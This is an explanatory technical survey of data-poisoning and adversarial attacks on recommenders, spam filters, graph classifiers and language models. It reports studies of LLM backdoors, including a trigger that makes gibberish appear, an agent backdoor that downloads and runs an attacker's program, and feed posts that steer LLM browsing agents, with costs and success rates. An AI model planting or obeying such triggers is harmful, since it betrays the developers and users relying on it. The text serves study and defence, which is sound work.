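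In 2020 Tommaso Di Noia, Daniele Malitesta and Felice Antonio Merra took photographs from a category that a fashion recommender rarely suggested, such as socks, and perturbed them until an image classifier labeled them as a more popular category, such as running shoes. The altered products changed position in people's recommendation lists, although the photographs looked almost the same to people. In 2021 Zhuoran Liu and Martha Larson attacked the ranking directly instead of going through a classifier's labels. They pointed out that recommenders that use images to rank new products are vulnerable to this kind of attack.

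A seller has little reason to look for the smallest change, because buyers never see the original photograph and only have to recognise the product.

### Shifting the vectors inside a recommender

Adversarial training for recommenders perturbs the vectors of users and items. Xiangnan He and colleagues did this in 2018 in adversarial personalised ranking, a version for recommenders that learn to rank clicked items above others. The ordinary loss for one user and one pair of items is

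ln(1 + exp(−lead)),

where the lead is the clicked item's score minus the other item's score.

Suppose the user's vector is (1, 0.5), the clicked item's is (1, 1) and the other item's is (1, 0.4). The scores are 1.5 and 1.2, so the lead is 0.3 and the loss is 0.55. Moving the user's vector by 0.5 in the worst direction, to (1, 0), makes both scores 1 and raises the loss to 0.69. Moving it by 0.5 at right angles to this, to (1.5, 0.5), changes neither the lead nor the loss, so the effect of a perturbation depends on its direction as well as its size, as it does with images.

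He and colleagues trained the recommender to minimise

loss(θ) + λ · loss(θ + Δ),

where Δ is the most harmful shift of size ε, estimated from a single gradient. The number λ sets how much the perturbed loss counts. They reported that this improved ordinary recommendations by 11.2% on average compared with the same model trained without it.

Nobody outside the company can edit these vectors directly, so the shift Δ is a tool for training and not a realistic attack.

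### Changing a real user's history

In a profile pollution attack, the attacker adds activity to a real person's history, as in the 2013 attack on YouTube, Amazon and Google. If the recommender later trains on the altered histories, the attack can affect other people too.

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Precision Profile Pollution Attack on Sequential Recommenders via Influence Function*, studied this training-time version. Their attacker adds one or two items to the end of every user's history in three of the five data sets. For each user, the algorithm tries every item in the catalogue and estimates its effect with an influence function:

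influence = −gᵀ (H + λI)⁻¹ (d′ − d).

Here g is the gradient of the attack loss with respect to the weights, and d and d′ are the gradients of the training loss on the original and altered histories. H is the curvature of the training loss, and λI keeps the matrix invertible. The algorithm adds the item with the greatest influence, then repeats the search if it is allowed to add another.

The published rule selects the item with the largest absolute influence. This is a mistake, because an item with a large positive influence would raise the attack loss and so demote the target. The results suggest that the program itself promoted the targets as intended. The table shows the results for SASRec, a sequential recommender.

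| Data | Items added per user | Target in top ten, no attack | Earlier gradient attack | Influence attack | Accuracy before and after the influence attack (HR@10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 2 | 13.5% | 35.3% | 48.7% | 66.3%, 60.4% |
| Steam games | 1 | 12.9% | 29.2% | 35.5% | 37.8%, 32.3% |
| Amazon beauty products | 1 | 10.3% | 32.5% | 43.2% | 26.5%, 22.9% |

The hit ratios are probably much higher than they would be if each target were ranked against the whole catalogue. With 3,416 films and ten places in each list, the average film can appear in only 0.3% of lists. Yet randomly chosen targets started with hit ratios between 10% and 17% on all five data sets, whose catalogues range from 3,416 to 57,638 items. Ratios this high would be expected if the researchers used the common shortcut of ranking each target against only about a hundred other items.

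Du and colleagues' figures show that their attack has little effect on unpopular items, although they write that it works for items of any popularity. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and gives more credit for higher ranks. With another recommender, NARM, the score rose from 0.202 to 0.639 for the most popular fifth of MovieLens films, but only from 0.005 to 0.008 for the least popular fifth. Across 20 combinations of recommender and dataset, unpopular targets scored above 0.015 only once.

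The attack also lowers recommendation accuracy by several percentage points, which an operator would be more likely to notice than the tiny changes that fake users usually cause. And it requires access to far more accounts for a change of similar size in the ℓ0 norm. Adding two films to each of 6,040 MovieLens histories makes 12,080 false entries and requires control of every real account. Sixty fake users with the average of 165 films each would make 9,900 false entries and require only 60 new accounts.

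An item added through profile pollution can also affect a sequential recommender at both training time and test time. The recommender trains on a person's history and later reads the same history to choose the next recommendation.

### Steering users through what they like

An attacker may not need access to anyone's account if the user can be led to change the history instead. Xing, He and Li (2026), in *The Like Trap*, simulated this with language-model agents that browse a social-media feed and like posts on a person's behalf. The recommender compares the text of each post with the user's profile and with the last five posts the agent liked:

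score = similarity to profile × (1 + average similarity to liked posts).

Suppose an ordinary post has a similarity of 0.80 to the profile and an attacker's post has 0.75. With no likes, the ordinary post ranks higher. Now suppose the agent has liked some of the attacker's earlier posts, and the attacker's new post has a similarity of 0.95 to them while the ordinary post has 0.70. The ordinary post then scores 0.80 × 1.70 = 1.36 and the attacker's scores 0.75 × 1.95 = 1.46, so the attacker's ranks higher.

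The attacker therefore writes a chain of posts in stages. The first stage closely matches the profile, and each later stage moves a little further from it while staying similar to the stage before. Xing and colleagues used five stages of 40 posts, added all 200 at once to a pool of 2,000 ordinary posts, and ran the simulation for 400 rounds with 50 user profiles. In each round the agent saw ten posts drawn at random from the 100 with the highest scores.

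The stages appeared roughly in the intended order. Posts from the last stage first filled half the feed after about 180 to 250 rounds on average, depending on the language model. Between 48 and 68 of the 200 posts became candidates only because of the likes, since they were otherwise too dissimilar to the profile. For some models, such as GPT-5.4-nano, the attacker's posts were no more attractive than ordinary ones, but the agent liked enough of them for the chain to work.

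This is a test-time attack, because the recommender never retrains. The attacker only adds posts, and the agent's own likes do the rest.

There is a limit to how far the chain can go. Let σ* be the profile similarity of the 100th-best ordinary post. Once the agent has liked only posts from the last stage, which closely resemble one another, a post from that stage with profile similarity σ scores about 2σ. The ordinary post scores about σ*(1 + σσ*). The attacker's post stays ahead only if

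σ ≥ σ* / (2 − σ*²).

With σ* at 0.80, the attacker can go down to 0.59. A real platform has far more than 2,000 posts, so the 100th-best post would be closer to the profile. With σ* at 0.95, the attacker can go down only to 0.87. The simulation also left out recency, popularity and other users. Agents instructed to seek variety were much less affected. The later posts were just less typical of the profile, so the experiment measured what reached the feed, not whether it harmed anyone.

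### Misleading a classifier while it learns

Outsiders can attack a classifier through its training if they supply some of the data. Spam filters are an early example, because many retrain on the email they receive. In another 2005 paper, Lowd and Meek found that retraining a filter defeats spam disguised with innocent words. But retraining also lets the spammer influence what the filter learns.

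Suppose a filter learns from 1,000 legitimate emails and 1,000 spam emails, and "invoice" occurs in 100 of the legitimate ones and 10 of the spam. The word is ten times as common in legitimate email, so the filter treats it as evidence that an email is legitimate. An attacker then sends 20 emails full of ordinary words, including "invoice", and the owner correctly marks them as spam. The word now occurs in 30 of 1,020 spam emails and is only 3.4 times as common in legitimate email. After 200 such emails, it would occur in 17.5% of the spam and 10% of the legitimate email, so the filter would treat it as evidence of spam.

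The same emails make the filter's evidence about every word they contain less reliable. In 2008 Blaine Nelson and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could use this effect to make the SpamBayes spam filter useless. The attack causes the filter to block legitimate email, whereas attackers usually want it to let spam through.

The spammer in this example adds records. An attacker can also make small changes to training images and leave their labels correct. Ali Shafahi and colleagues described how in 2018. The attacker wants a classifier to misread one particular test image t, say a photograph of a plane, as a frog. Starting from an ordinary picture of a frog, b, the attacker solves

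minimise ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²,

where f gives the network's internal features. The solution x still looks like the frog, but to the network it resembles the plane. A person labels it "frog", correctly. When the classifier trains on it, the region around those features becomes "frog", and the unaltered photograph of the plane falls into it.

This attack closely resembles the penalty method for finding adversarial examples, but it perturbs an image in the training data and leaves the target image, the one the classifier gets wrong, untouched. One altered image was enough when the defender retrained only the last layer of an existing network. When the defender trained the whole network, the attack needed about 50 altered images, each with a faint overlay of the target image.

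Such an image can count as an edit or an addition. It is made by altering an original, so a norm can measure the change, which must be small for the label to stay believable. But if the attacker posts the image on the web and someone collects it, the data set gains a new record.

### Fake nodes in a graph

Some classifiers label the nodes of a network, such as papers linked by citations or accounts linked by friendships. A graph neural network predicts each node's label from the features of that node and its neighbours. In 2018 Daniel Zügner, Amir Akbarnejad and Stephan Günnemann attacked such models by changing a few existing links and features. An outsider often can't edit other people's records, so later researchers, including Yiwei Sun and colleagues in 2020, studied node injection, in which attackers add fake nodes and link them to real ones.

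Suppose a classifier averages one feature over a paper and the papers linked to it, then labels the paper "biology" if the average is positive and "physics" if it is negative. A paper with the value 0.4 is linked to two others with the values 0.6 and 0.2, so the average is 0.4 and the label is "biology". If an attacker adds a fake paper that cites the first one and has the value −2, the average falls to (0.4 + 0.6 + 0.2 − 2) / 4 = −0.2 and the label changes to "physics".

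The example involves no retraining, so adding nodes is not always a training-time attack, although an attacker can also add them before training to change the weights. In a recommender that works on a network of users and items, a fake user is also a fake node, and its clicks are its links. Adding and editing overlap here too, because a link to a new node also changes an existing node's list of neighbours.

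### Web pages that language models learn from

Developers train language models on text from the web, where anyone can publish, and an attacker can alter content that is already there. Some data sets list only the web addresses of their images, so someone who buys an expired domain can replace the images there after the data set's makers have checked them. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, an attacker could use this method to alter 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images, for roughly $60.

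Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, examined public comments instead. They simulated the comments on stored copies of web pages, so they altered no live site. Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had a comment section. The software that extracts text kept 71.9% of the simulated comments, and 5.5% of those survived the filters that developers use to remove poor text. The chance that an attempt on a random page reaches the training data is therefore

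0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.13%.

Getting 250 documents into the data would take attempts on about 190,000 pages. Most of the failures are pages without a comment section, so only about 6,300 comments would be posted. The size of an attacker's budget therefore depends heavily on whether it is measured in pages tried, comments posted or records that reach training. Studies of fake users usually count only records that reach training, because they assume that the operator accepts every account.

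### The study of 250 documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues asked how many malicious documents an attacker needs as models and their training data grow. They planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Each malicious document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens (the word fragments a language model processes). A model that learned the pattern would produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

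They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per weight. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text, to separate the effect of more data from that of a larger model. For each of these eight set-ups, they trained three models with 100 malicious documents, three with 250 and three with 500, for a total of 72 models.

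The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, about a twentieth of the share. The backdoor was equally strong in both models.

Smaller experiments gave similar results. In one, the researchers continued training an existing model so that a trigger made it switch from English to German, and varied the malicious share of the training data from 0.1% to 5%. Success depended mainly on how many malicious examples the model was trained on. In another, they fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

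This result is limited because the main experiment tried only three quantities of documents. It shows that every model size needs between 100 and 250, but the number could still grow up to 2.5-fold with size within that range. The attack also trained models to produce gibberish, which is an easy behaviour to learn. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and they found that further training on clean text can weaken the language-switching backdoor. Rewriting the training data might also remove the attack before it reaches the model. When Graf and colleagues passed several kinds of malicious text through a rewriting program, it removed the signal from gibberish attacks but kept about two thirds of the false claims.

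In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to produce a harder behaviour, in which a command-line AI agent downloads and runs an attacker's program when it meets a trigger, even after the developer has trained it further on clean data. The table shows results for a trigger made of rare characters. An attack succeeds if the agent issues the command in at least one of 32 attempts.

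| Weights in the model | Malicious documents | Share of training text | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 250 | 0.0003% | 0.0% |
| 0.6 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 250 | 0.0001% | 0.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 4 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |

Neither the number of documents nor their share predicts success here, but each row is a single run, and three runs of the last set-up ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%. The safest conclusion is that 250 documents were not enough. Using 250 documents also failed at all three model sizes with another trigger, an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name. At a share of 0.1%, that trigger worked 92.7% of the time on the largest model and 13.1% on the smallest.

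### A number or a share?

The attacker's share of the training data can still matter, despite the 250-document result. A rare trigger occurs nowhere in the clean text, so adding more clean text gives the model no evidence against what it learned from the attacker's documents. Clean records that are relevant to what the attacker is trying to teach the model can weaken the attack or sometimes strengthen it.

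General damage to a model depends on the share of its training data that is corrupted. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the training text without a trigger and measured how much worse the model predicted clean text. The damage was roughly C · εᵃ, where ε is the corrupted share and C and a depend on the model and the length of training. The clean and corrupted text have opposing effects on the same predictions.

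*Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* also reports an attack that depends on the share of fine-tuning examples that are poisoned. The attack makes a model favor a chosen subject, and 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 with 6,000. That comparison alone is weak evidence that the share matters, because the attack may already have reached full strength at 2,000 poisoned examples.

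*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that adding clean examples to a fixed set of poisoned ones made a backdoor stronger. In one experiment, the trigger was meant to make a model answer in German, but a model fine-tuned only on the poisoned examples, which were lists of numbers, never did. This is because every poisoned example contains both the trigger and the task, so the model cannot learn from them which one goes with the behaviour. Adding clean examples of the same task without the trigger lets it learn that the behaviour goes with the trigger. For training sets of a fixed size, the effect was strongest at intermediate shares of poisoned examples and nearly absent when the data was all clean or all poisoned.

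The same reasoning applies to fake users. If a recommender learns only from star ratings, fake ratings for a film are weighed mainly against that film's real ratings, so the number of fake ratings matters more than the size of the site. If the recommender is also trained to predict 0 for every missing click, fake users' share of all users matters more. A budget of fake users equal to 1% of real users can therefore be large for one recommender and small for another.
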